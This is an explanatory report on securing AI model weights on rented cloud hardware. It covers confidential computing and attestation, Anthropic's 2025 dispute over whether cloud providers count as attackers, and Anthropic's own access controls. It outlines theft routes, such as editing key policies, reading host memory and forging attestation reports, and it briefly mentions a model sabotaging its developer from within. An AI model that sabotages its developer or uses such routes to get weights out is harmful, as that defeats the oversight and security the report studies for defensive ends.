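# Running AI models on other companies' computers: zero trust, confidential computing and the limits of trust in the provider

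## Who can read a model's weights on rented computers

Companies that develop large AI models often train them and serve them to customers on computers rented from another company, the provider. The provider buys the hardware, staffs the buildings and repairs what breaks, while the developer, as the tenant, uses the machines over a network. The developer puts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, on those machines. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or the restrictions it placed on the model's use.

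A model's weights are easy to take away because they are just sequences of numbers in one or more files, as The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* explains. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

A developer that rents computers lets the provider decide who can enter the data centre, a decision the developer would make itself if it owned the building. Several kinds of safeguard are meant to compensate: access rules that the developer enforces itself, hardware that keeps data encrypted while a program uses it, and outside inspection of the provider. Judging any of these safeguards requires knowing where the weights are exposed and to whom.

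### From storage to the GPU

The weights start out as an encrypted file in the provider's storage service. A key management service usually holds the key and decrypts on request for the accounts named in a policy. A thief who copies only the stored file cannot read it, but may keep it in case a later break-in exposes the key or a mathematical advance breaks the encryption.

The policy on who may use a key is easier to attack than the encryption. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a thief who takes over the tenant's administrator account. He finds the encrypted weights, looks up which key protects them, adds himself to the policy and asks the key service to decrypt them. The provider runs the key service, so it has physical and network access to it and could bypass the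 policy altogether.

To run the model, a program in the tenant's virtual machine fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them in the memory of the physical server, the host. The provider's hypervisor (the software that divides one server into several virtual machines) and an administrator with full rights on the host can ordinarily read the memory of every virtual machine on it. Another tenant on the same host cannot, unless they find a flaw in the hypervisor that lets them escape their own virtual machine. Someone who can open the server's case may also be able to read the memory, for example by chilling the chips so that they keep their contents through a restart (a "cold boot" attack).

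The weights travel from host memory over a link called PCIe to the graphics processor (GPU), which does the model's arithmetic. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's GPU protections, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) assume that anyone who controls the host can eavesdrop on this link and tamper with it. The link is also physically exposed, and an attacker with special hardware can inject traffic into it, according to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024).

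The weights end up as plaintext in the GPU's own memory, because the GPU cannot compute on them otherwise. In ordinary mode, Gu and colleagues write, administrators on the host can freely read and change that memory through address windows that the card exposes over PCIe. Reading the memory chips directly is much harder. They sit inside the GPU's package, and an attacker who cuts it open will quite likely destroy it. In ordinary mode he has no need to. (Even with its protections on, the H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU, leaves this memory unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).)

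The table gives the position in ordinary hosting, without special hardware protection.

| Where the weights are | Tenant's staff | Other tenants | Provider's administrators | Someone with the machine open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Anyone who may use the key or edit its policy | No | Through the provider's own key service | Unreadable data only |
| Host memory | Administrators of the virtual machine | Only through a hypervisor flaw | Yes | Yes, for instance by cold boot |
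| PCIe link | Have the data at both ends anyway | Only through a hypervisor flaw | Yes, by controlling the host | Yes, with special hardware |
| GPU memory | Anyone who can run programs on the GPU | Through a flaw, or if nobody wiped the memory between users | Yes, over PCIe | Directly only with great difficulty; over PCIe, yes |

Providers encrypt stored files and network traffic, which is often what people mean when they call data in the cloud "encrypted". This covers the first row. Encryption at rest protects the data on a disk that someone steals or throws away, and encryption in transit protects data travelling over a cable. Neither protects the data once a program has opened the file. Payment-card rules reflect the same limit. SecurityMetrics' *What's Changed with 4.0.1?* explains that since 31 March 2025 companies may no longer rely on full-disk encryption to protect card data, because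 it works only while the machine is off. A server that answers customers all day stays on, so it has the same problem.

Running a model means multiplying its weights by the user's input, and the chip needs the decrypted weights to do this. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by computing on the weights while they are still encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that large models need.

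### Four attackers

Some people in the table are more dangerous than others, and a safeguard that stops one may do nothing against another. Four kinds of attacker cover most cases.

An outsider with stolen credentials logs in as a member of the tenant's staff, possibly from another continent. Everything he does looks to the provider like a customer using its own account. The thief who edits the key policy is this kind of attacker.

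Another legitimate tenant on the same hardware could try to read the model's weights. The tenant would need a flaw in the hypervisor, or memory that nobody cleared before they got the machine.

A single provider insider is one employee, contractor or executive of the provider who has administrative rights or a key to the server room. This person doesn't need to exploit a security flaw, because the job already gives them access. But they act alone and have to get past the provider's safeguards, such as approvals, logs and a colleague in the room.

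The provider acting as a company has no such obstacles. It writes the hypervisor, runs the key service, keeps the logs and decides which staff see them, so having the provider monitor its own staff doesn't protect against the company itself. An intruder who has taken over all of the provider's systems has much the same power, regardless of what management wants.

### Compensating controls and zero trust

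In security standards, a compensating control is a safeguard that a company uses in place of one it cannot apply. The fullest definition is in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the rulebook for businesses that handle card payments. A business may use a compensating control only if a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint keeps it from meeting a requirement as written. The substitute must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement, give "a similar level of defense", go beyond what the rules already demand, and address any extra risk created by not meeting the original requirement. An assessor reviews the control every year. Under the Council's later guidance, *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, nobody who helped to design a control may assess it. In its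 shorter glossary entry, *compensating controls*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says the substitute has to provide "equivalent or comparable protection".

An example from the card standard shows what "similar" means. Businesses must encrypt administrators' passwords in transit so that nobody can intercept them. A business that cannot do this may not offer longer passwords and account lockouts instead, because those protect against guessing, not interception. If a business cannot yet patch a flaw, the PCI Security Standards Council accepts a combination of isolating the affected network, letting only the necessary devices reach it, and monitoring all traffic to it, because each measure addresses the route an attacker would take.

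The card rules do not govern model weights, but the same test can be applied to them. The tenant has lost control over who can touch the machine, so a substitute has to protect against people who can touch it. Stricter logins for the tenant's own staff may be useful, but they protect against different people. Also, compensating controls are for businesses that cannot meet a requirement. A developer that could build its own data centre but rents because renting is quicker might have trouble persuading an assessor that it qualifies.

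Zero trust is the approach most often proposed for a tenant's own defences. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST publication, defines it as a set of ideas for making accurate, "least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network treated as already compromised. Older designs put a firewall around the company network and trusted whatever was inside, so an attacker who got through could move freely. Under zero trust, requests from inside the network get the same scrutiny as requests from outside.

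In the NIST model, two components handle each request. A policy decision point decides whether to grant access based on the requester, the device and the circumstances, and a policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection accordingly. NIST calls the area beyond the enforcement point the implicit trust zone, where everyone is trusted to the level set by the last check. Rose and colleagues compare it to the gate area of an airport, where passengers and crew who have passed the security checkpoint move around without being screened again. The designer's task is to shrink this zone by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to the resource it protects.

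Zero trust suits rented computers up to a point. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* expressly assumes that some of an organisation's resources sit on infrastructure it does not own, and checking the person and device on each request makes it harder for an outsider to use stolen credentials. But these checks govern only the traffic that passes through them. One of the provider's administrators can copy a host's memory without sending a request to the tenant's decision point, so the checks do not stop the copying. If the decision point itself runs on the provider's machines, the provider can tamper with it too.

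"Zero trust" is also used to describe a different safeguard, usually called confidential computing, which protects against different attackers. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* applies the term to hardware that removes the need to trust the host's operator.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing protects data in use by running the program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties of a TEE. Nothing outside it, including the operating system kernel, can read its memory. Debugging tools that could observe or alter the program are disabled. The TEE can also produce signed proof of what it is running.

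In cloud computing, the TEE is commonly a whole virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with its own key, so an administrator who dumps that memory gets ciphertext. To send data to the GPU, software inside the TEE encrypts it again and places it in a shared buffer. The GPU then fetches and decrypts it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes such buffers on NVIDIA's newer chips.

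Encryption of this kind gives the tenant little protection if the provider can pass off an ordinary machine as a real TEE. Before the weights are decrypted, a five-step procedure called attestation checks that the TEE is real. The details below come from Gu and colleagues for an NVIDIA GPU and, for the last step, from Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

1. The machine performs a measured boot. As it starts, it computes a cryptographic hash, or measurement, of the firmware and software it loads. If anyone has changed a single byte, the hash comes out different.
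2. The hardware issues a signed report of these measurements. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture, and the GPU combines this secret with its firmware measurements to derive the key that signs the report.
3. A verifier, which is a program the tenant relies on, checks the chain of signatures. Five certificates lead from the signing key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, each vouching for the one below. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, since a corrupted driver could supply a false one, and asks NVIDIA's servers whether the company has revoked any of the others.
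4. The verifier compares the measurements with the expected values. NVIDIA publishes these for its firmware and drivers. For the program that will load the weights, the tenant needs a value from a build it trusts. One mismatch and the machine fails.
5. The key service releases the decryption key. The TEE has put a freshly made public key into its report, and the service encrypts the weights' key so that only the holder of the matching private key, the TEE itself, can open it.

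Until the fifth step, the provider holds only an encrypted file. After that, the weights exist in readable form, but only inside the TEE. In theory, this protects the weights from an administrator who reads the machine's memory, which zero trust as NIST defines it does not do.

Confidential computing moves trust from the provider to a root of trust, a component or signing key that every check in the chain assumes is trustworthy but cannot test. For the GPU, this is the secret in the chip together with NVIDIA's root certificate. A thief who extracts a valid signing key can forge a report for an unprotected machine, and the key service will then send him the key that decrypts the weights.

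If the tenant uses the provider's own key service, the provider can in principle skip the attestation and take the key, so even the most elaborate TEE gives no assurance against the provider acting as a company. The tenant can instead run the key service on its own premises or inside a TEE, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that both options are difficult to engineer.

A successful attestation also shows only that the expected program is running, and that program may still have a flaw that leaks the weights. An attacker can exploit this by starting an old, faulty version that the tenant forgot to remove from the approved list. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body behind the definition, aims only to stop reading a TEE's contents from being an "economically or logically viable attack" for anyone who owns, operates or has hacked the machine. This standard depends on what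 an attack costs, and an attacker may be willing to pay a great deal for a leading model's weights.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Someone who reads the weights without permission breaches their confidentiality. ASPR's *Appendix B*, a US health-department glossary, uses NIST's wording to define confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. Integrity means that nobody alters data or programs without permission. In practice the two are hard to separate, because an attacker who can alter the program that loads the weights can make it send them out. Confidential computing aims to protect both.

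Confidential computing can keep a provider from reading a model's weights, but it does not guarantee availability, meaning timely and reliable access. NVIDIA notes that the operator of the machines can still refuse to start a workload or shut it down, and Gu and colleagues put such attacks outside the scope of the protection. A tenant worried about this can also rent from a second provider, but that places another copy of the weights on another company's computers.

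## Anthropic's dispute over whether its cloud providers count as attackers

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, accused Anthropic of breaking a written promise to protect its models' weights against corporate espionage teams. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned that weights are at most as secure as the computers of the companies that host them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all hosting copies or about to, and he saw little to stop a team at one of these companies from taking one. Two people at Anthropic replied, and much of the argument that followed was about the word "insiders". Anthropic had excluded certain insiders from the promise six months earlier, and it was unclear whether they could include a provider's staff.

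### The text of the policy

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. At the time, the policy required stronger sets of protections as models became more dangerous. Anthropic first applied one of these sets, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). ASL-3 has two parts, one covering misuse of the model by customers and the other covering theft of its weights.

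Version 2.2 of the policy, in force during the dispute, committed Anthropic to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It listed the attackers it meant: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It left out state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can build new attacks from zero-day flaws (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about).

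A footnote to the words "internal employees" narrows the promise further. Anthropic distinguished a "basic" insider, who has no access to the systems that process weights, from a "sophisticated" one, who has standing access to them or can request temporary access. It promised robust controls against basic insiders only. Until 14 May 2025 the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but an amendment that day excluded every sophisticated insider, whether or not a state was involved. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its public history of the policy.

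Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The main danger that led to ASL-3 was a model that helps people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That danger grows with the number of people who can use the model without its safeguards, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards for all kinds of requests) was more likely than theft to give large numbers of people such access. In its view, the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal a model would hardly change the risk. The other danger was a model that automates AI research, and there Anthropic worried mostly about the model sabotaging the company from within.

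Another clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the security criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards, so moving the weights to someone else's data centre did not lower the standard. But the clause required only documentation, which went to Anthropic's chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The public was to get an overview.

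### Habryka's argument

Habryka began by noting that Amazon and Google offer Claude in many regions, and that Microsoft had just announced it would too. He inferred that copies of Claude's weights sit in many ordinary data centres, without the precautions of the clouds that providers build for secret government work.

He thought it quite unlikely that Anthropic has cameras in those buildings, or entry records that the provider cannot alter. Even if it had cameras, Anthropic would have to take the provider's word for where the servers are and whether the cameras cover them. With an executive's approval, a team at the provider could edit the entry log. The team could also wait until Anthropic requests a new machine and direct the request to one it has prepared.

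Habryka argued that once the team has a machine to itself, a competent group could read the weights out of it without much difficulty. He relied on the design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which sets out what a data centre would need to withstand this. Most of those measures were not standard practice, and he took the paper's existence as a sign that Anthropic's providers lacked them. That inference is weaker than the rest of his argument, because a large customer may already have privately negotiated the safeguards that a paper recommends. In an earlier thread, Habryka had allowed that Anthropic might have special arrangements, though he doubted it.

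He also addressed the exclusions. He did not think the provider's team belonged among the ten or so very capable groups, because it would need neither a zero-day flaw nor state backing. He added that if Amazon and Google counted as such groups, enough other organisations would also count to push the list well past ten. Everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic.

Habryka thought a theft was unlikely. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies has an espionage team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Assuming only a company with a capable team would try, these guesses imply roughly a one-in-eight chance of an attempt within a year if such a team exists.

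Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, told Habryka on Twitter that the idea was absurd, because getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain. Habryka answered with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on whether it has the best model, stolen weights make this ten percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is then 3% of the company's value, so the theft pays unless exposure would destroy more than 30% of that value. Hodak replied that this was not an ordinary business calculation, because the executives would go to prison. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests for what he considered a smaller gain.

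Habryka was less concerned about the danger than about whether Anthropic's security promises meant anything. He wrote that hosting the weights this way was not especially reckless, and that he had long found the company's security commitments unrealistically ambitious. In a postscript, he added that he understood Microsoft's data centres to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's, so outside hackers might get in as well. He said he was "really not confident" of this and gave no evidence for it.

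### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered first. He wrote that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, "and cloud environments are no different". He said the company had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named, and that he would have agreed it was in violation if it had. He added that Anthropic would eventually "do so for ASL-4+", apparently meaning that stricter protections would cover the clouds too, and that he could not discuss specific partnerships.

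Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights, even with the backing of its own senior executives. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May amendment had dealt with the concern. The two answers are compatible, but together they give less assurance than the first seems to. If ASL-3 excludes a provider's executives from the attackers it covers, it can apply in full to every rented machine and still offer no protection against them.

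Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, said openly that the threat Habryka described was out of scope. He also found it implausible. He did not think these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such theft until AI is far more capable than it was then. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, says Karnofsky went on to lead the development of version 3 of the policy.

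Karnofsky cited the definition of "insider" used by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which seemed to him to fit his reading better than Habryka's. He thought people with authorised access form a natural group wherever they work. He argued that securing anything against them is hard, and that a company already has selfish reasons to keep them few and vet them well, so a further promise adds little. His own worry about models at this level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought stopping most opportunistic thieves would be enough to address it.

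Habryka objected that the footnote would then exclude some 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the readers he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners have authorised access to the weights. The footnote, however, refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which a technician with a key to the server room has. Karnofsky conceded that he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves, and even after asking around he did not know why the policy was worded differently.

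This concession changed his position. In his last comment he wrote that the attackers Anthropic must stop include a partner's employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic is highly protected against them, but he said that the decision was not his and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. In the final reply, Habryka wrote that he thought the claim was unlikely to be true.

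| Who might take the weights | Habryka's reading | Karnofsky's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer who works with the weights | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Provider's technician who can open the server but may not access the weights | In scope | In scope |
| Provider's employee with authorised access to the weights | In scope | Out of scope |
| Provider's executive who orders a theft | In scope | Out of scope in his first reply, unclear after his last |

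The wording of version 2.2 supports Habryka's view of who counts as an insider. Anthropic attached the footnote to the phrase "internal employees", and in its changelog it justified the exclusion by the small number of "employees" who could steal a model. Habryka also reported that between five and fifteen people, several with a background in security, agreed with him, as did the chatbots he consulted. This is weaker evidence than the wording, since he chose whom to ask. He was 75% confident that a neutral third party would side with him.

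By the end, both sides accepted that the promise covers copies in the cloud and that an unauthorised technician counts as an attacker. They also agreed that the policy needed clearer wording. Habryka suggested an explicit exception for large providers or, failing that, replacing or at least defining the word "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for clarification in the next version.

The dispute did not settle whether a provider's executives are in scope, or whether a provider's team could extract the weights. Nobody offered direct evidence on the second question. Habryka based his argument on what data centres usually lack, and laboratory attacks on machines that the attacker can open give his view some support. One commenter countered that Amazon has built its servers so that none of its staff can read customer data. Clinton could not discuss the arrangements, which may be sensible security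 but means that outsiders cannot check them.

In an earlier thread on the same subject, another commenter had complained that this was unfair to Anthropic. He argued that every company that rents computers relies on compensating controls, and that Habryka had not shown that Anthropic's were inadequate. The payment-card rules, however, put the burden of proof on the business that uses the compensating control. Anthropic's policy also put the burden on Anthropic, but had the company assess itself.

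Someone else in the November thread pointed out that excluding insiders at all is a problem because criminals often break in by taking over an insider's account. If Anthropic has no strong protection against staff with access to the systems that process weights, it may have little against criminals who hijack their accounts, and criminals are in scope.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund found that it keeps the existing ASL-3 protections but weakens future commitments. Protection against theft by states, which the old policy would have required for more capable models, is now only an industry recommendation. The "ASL-4" standards that Clinton had mentioned three months earlier no longer appear.

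Four small revisions followed, the latest being version 3.4 of 8 July 2026. In that version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. The main text now describes these protections by their components, such as classifiers, access controls and "a number of noteworthy security controls", rather than by which attackers they should stop. It no longer contains the clause on third-party environments that Habryka accused Anthropic of breaking, nor does it include the clarification Karnofsky wanted on whether a provider's staff are insiders.

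Some passages still bear on providers. The officer responsible for the policy must review major contracts, such as "deployment partnerships", for consistency with it. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the developer's own chief executive. It also recommends calibrating security to the strongest attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers bound by such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. By that reasoning, a competitor that hosts the weights is a threat as long as no such regime exists, though Anthropic does not draw this conclusion or commit itself to the recommendation.

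Anthropic now describes its security measures in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It may redact details to protect trade secrets or to comply with a contract with another company, and an agreement with a cloud provider could easily require this. It must bring in an outside reviewer if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that passes the threshold for automating AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review. Otherwise it doesn't need one, and Williams and Freund say the company is then "grading its own homework".

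Self-reporting can reveal problems, but sometimes late. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the second of these documents, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. The classifier guards against misuse, not theft, but it was part of the same ASL-3 protections and ran under Anthropic's own control. A fault in a provider's building would be harder for Anthropic to find.

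### Measuring the dispute against outside standards

Anthropic both wrote the promise and interprets it, so standards written by others are a useful comparison. The best known comes from RAND, a US research organisation, whose 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals looking for easy targets, SL3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders, SL4 routine operations by the most capable states, and SL5 those states' top-priority operations.

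The AI security newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. SL3 covers insider threats, so ASL-3, as Anthropic amended it in May 2025, requires less protection against insiders than SL3 does. It is again unclear whether RAND would count a provider's staff as insiders. A participant in the LessWrong thread searched RAND's report and found that its examples of insiders are almost always a company's own employees, but one passage introduces them with "e.g.", so the category may include others.

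A cloud provider acting as a company fits none of RAND's security levels well, because they classify attackers by skill, people and money. The SL3 attacker is comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and Amazon could easily exceed that. But a provider needs much less skill and money than an outsider for the same theft, because it already has access to the building. A state's hackers might spend most of their budget getting the access that the provider's technicians have in their normal work.

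One of RAND's most urgent recommendations is to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, which is hard to do while serving Claude from many regions of three clouds. RAND also recommends confidential computing, which would matter most on machines the developer does not own.

RAND proposes measures for SL5 that hardly any commercial data centre has. One is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, copying a model with a trillion weights would take more than three weeks. RAND also proposes networks cut off from the outside, and hardware that lets a model answer queries but never releases its weights. These measures are weaker in a rented building than in the developer's own, because the provider installs the limited connection and can install another one beside it. A tenant aiming for SL5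 would therefore need to post its own guards in a separate part of the building, or use hardware that is protected against the building's owner.

SL5 remains a research goal. Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky, in explaining version 3, claimed that security at that level is not currently possible. By April 2026 Anthropic had started what it calls moonshot projects, which explore unusual ways to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

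The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is closer to a rulebook. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security chapter says they must state which attackers they defend against, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. They should keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, and encrypt the weights in storage and in transit. They should also limit access to data centres to staff who need it, and inspect the sites for unauthorised people and devices. The code also lists confidential computing with attestation, where the developer's threat analysis calls for it. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, similar to the card industry's compensating controls.

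A developer that rents computers cannot guard the doors or search the server room itself, so it has to require the provider to do so by contract. This works against a stranger who walks in and, to some extent, against a single dishonest technician. It does little against the provider as a company, because the provider would be inspecting itself. The code leaves each developer to decide whether its host counts as an attacker, and Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed about that decision.

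### Renting from a competitor

The dispute had concerned three companies whose main business with Anthropic was selling it computing power, although Google also develops its own leading models. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a data centre from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models that compete with Claude. Musk had been attacking Anthropic in public three months earlier. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), he had called the company "evil" before he agreed to the deal.

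Anthropic needed the machines because it had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. This forced it to limit how much customers could use Claude. Axios reported that Anthropic would get all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, while xAI would use a separate site, Colossus 2.

The separation turned out to be incomplete. SpaceX described the agreements in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. According to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic gets capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II", and SpaceX is training Grok 5 at Colossus II. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a reduced fee in the first two months. This would total about $45 billion over the full term, but either side can end the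 agreements on 90 days' notice.

Claude's weights are therefore in a building that a competitor's parent company owns and staffs. Under Habryka's reading of version 2.2, an espionage team at xAI or SpaceX would clearly have been in scope, but version 3 was already in force when Anthropic signed.

The S-1 passage covers capacity, price and termination, but not who may enter the halls or open a server. Anthropic's most specific public statement applies to all its suppliers. On its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) states that vendors hosting its data or infrastructure accept additional contractual security terms and must maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. Such terms may well help against outsiders and careless staff, but they do not show whether the weights at Colossus sit in encrypted memory, who controls the keys, or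 whether xAI's engineers can reach the same network.

### What contracts and the law can do

SpaceX has strong commercial reasons not to steal the weights. It would risk losing $15 billion a year from a customer that uses machines xAI had little use for, and no other developer would want to rent from it afterwards. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have similar reasons, because their cloud businesses depend on customers trusting them with valuable data. Hodak's case rested mainly on these incentives, which are probably Anthropic's best protection against a provider's management. They offer less protection against an individual employee, who could sell a copy without bearing the company's loss of revenue.

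An individual who steals a trade secret in the United States also commits a federal crime and can be sentenced to up to ten years in prison. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, which Hodak cited, lets the owner sue in federal court, and in extraordinary cases a judge can order the seizure of stolen material before the defendant hears of the lawsuit. But the law protects a secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it, so if a developer put its weights on a competitor's machines with no contractual or technical safeguards, its claim might be in doubt.

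Deterrence of either kind depends on detection. Copying weights leaves the original in place, and the provider keeps many of the records that would show the copying. A thief also doesn't have to run the stolen model where anyone can see it. Habryka mentioned that an executive might study Claude's weights for details of its architecture. A competitor could use what it learned in its next model, and Anthropic would have trouble proving where the ideas came from. The result of Habryka's calculation about Microsoft depends mostly on the assumed 10% chance of getting caught. At 50%, the theft would stop being profitable once exposure cost more than 6% of the company's value.

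If a cloud provider copied a developer's weights, the developer could win damages in court, but that would not undo the copying. Cloud contracts also commonly cap what the provider owes, often at about a year's fees. Such a cap in the SpaceX agreements would be $15 billion. Axios reported in May 2026 that investors were expected to value Anthropic at close to $900 billion, and much of that value lies in models that other companies cannot run.

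A provider's contractual promise of confidentiality does not override a government order to hand over data, and most contracts make an exception for such orders. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid order can require an American provider to produce data that it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Other governments have powers over data centres on their own territory, and some orders forbid the provider to tell its customer. Habryka and Karnofsky did not discuss this case. The closest provision in version 2.2 excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, so ASL-3 probably never covered it. If only the tenant holds the key, the provider can hand over only an encrypted file, but a government can also demand the key from the tenant.

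A contract also cannot keep the machines running. A provider may go bankrupt, lose its power supply or obey an order to shut down, and the customer's remedy is again money. Under the SpaceX agreements, the provider, which competes with Anthropic, can lawfully withdraw the capacity after 90 days without needing a reason. Anthropic would have that long to replace more than 220,000 GPUs or start limiting its customers again.

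## Zero-trust controls run by the tenant: Anthropic's 2025 measures

A developer that rents computers can still choose which of its own employees, laptops and programs may access the model weights. Anthropic explained how it does this in the May 2025 report that accompanied Claude Opus 4. It had added more than 100 security controls to meet ASL-3 and described a handful in some detail. Most of these are standard parts of a zero-trust design.

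Anthropic planned the controls around six routes of attack: hacked employee devices, compromised suppliers, physical break-ins, attacks on cloud-hosted systems, accounts that gain more rights than they should have, and data theft. It considered attacks on cloud providers, which it counted as supply-chain attacks. But its examples of physical attacks covered only its own offices and the coercion of its employees, not the data centres that hold the weights.

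### How a zero-trust system decides on a request

Suppose an engineer wants to copy a model's weights to a test machine. In the architecture NIST published in 2020, her request first reaches a policy enforcement point, in this case a gateway in front of the storage. The gateway holds the request and queries the policy decision point, which NIST divides into a policy engine and a policy administrator. The engine grants or refuses access and logs the result, and the administrator carries out the decision. If the engine grants access, the administrator issues a credential for that session and signals the gateway to open the connection. If the engine later revokes access, the administrator signals the gateway to close it.

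The engine needs evidence about the engineer and her laptop. Her password and security key establish who she is. A certificate shows that the company issued the laptop, and a program on it reports whether it has current patches and an encrypted disk. The engine may also use the time, the location and the engineer's usual behaviour. According to NIST, the engine can either require every condition to be met or compare a weighted score with a threshold. Requiring every condition seems safer for protecting model weights, because under a scoring system an engineer's good record could make up for an unknown laptop.

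A server that restarts at night and loads the model weights has nobody there to touch a security key, so it needs a workload identity, a credential that identifies the program making the request. In a rented cloud, the provider usually supplies this credential. The server requests a token from a service on its host, and the provider's identity system certifies that the virtual machine has a certain role. The storage service then accepts the token much as it would accept an employee's login.

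These credentials expire quickly, which leaves a thief little time to use a stolen one. By February 2026 Anthropic required users of its privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. A thief could still take 450 gigabytes in an hour at one gigabit per second. He could also keep access to the employee's laptop and wait for her to log in again.

Logs help when a request was valid but the person behind it was an impostor. Anthropic collects its security logs centrally and has software search them for unusual patterns. It also sets up honeypots, decoy systems that no employee has a reason to touch.

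### Approval by a second person

An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic enforces these rules in its access-management system and still listed them among its protections in July 2026. They are meant to hinder an outsider who has taken over one employee's account, who would also need to take over a second account or deceive an approver. They also make theft harder for a single dishonest employee.

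Two employees who work together can defeat the control, and a careless approver weakens it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that employees who approve its coding agent's commands seemed easy to fool with a command that merely looked relevant, probably because almost everything they review is harmless. Requests for weights are presumably much rarer than such commands, which should help approvers stay alert.

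The rule covers employees, but the servers that answer customers load the weights without anyone's approval, so an attacker who takes over one of these servers doesn't need approval either. Anthropic can limit this risk by giving fewer accounts permanent access. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but does not give the number remaining. Anthropic's internal services must now also verify each other's identity before they communicate, so a program that an intruder has planted on the network cannot get data from a service just by requesting it.

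### Devices, logins and code

Several controls protect against an outsider who starts with an employee's laptop or password. Anthropic's laptops run only software the company has approved in advance, a method called binary allowlisting. The operating system enforces the list, which stops malware however it arrived. Anthropic claimed only that this control, together with its detection software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". An attacker can still misuse an approved program.

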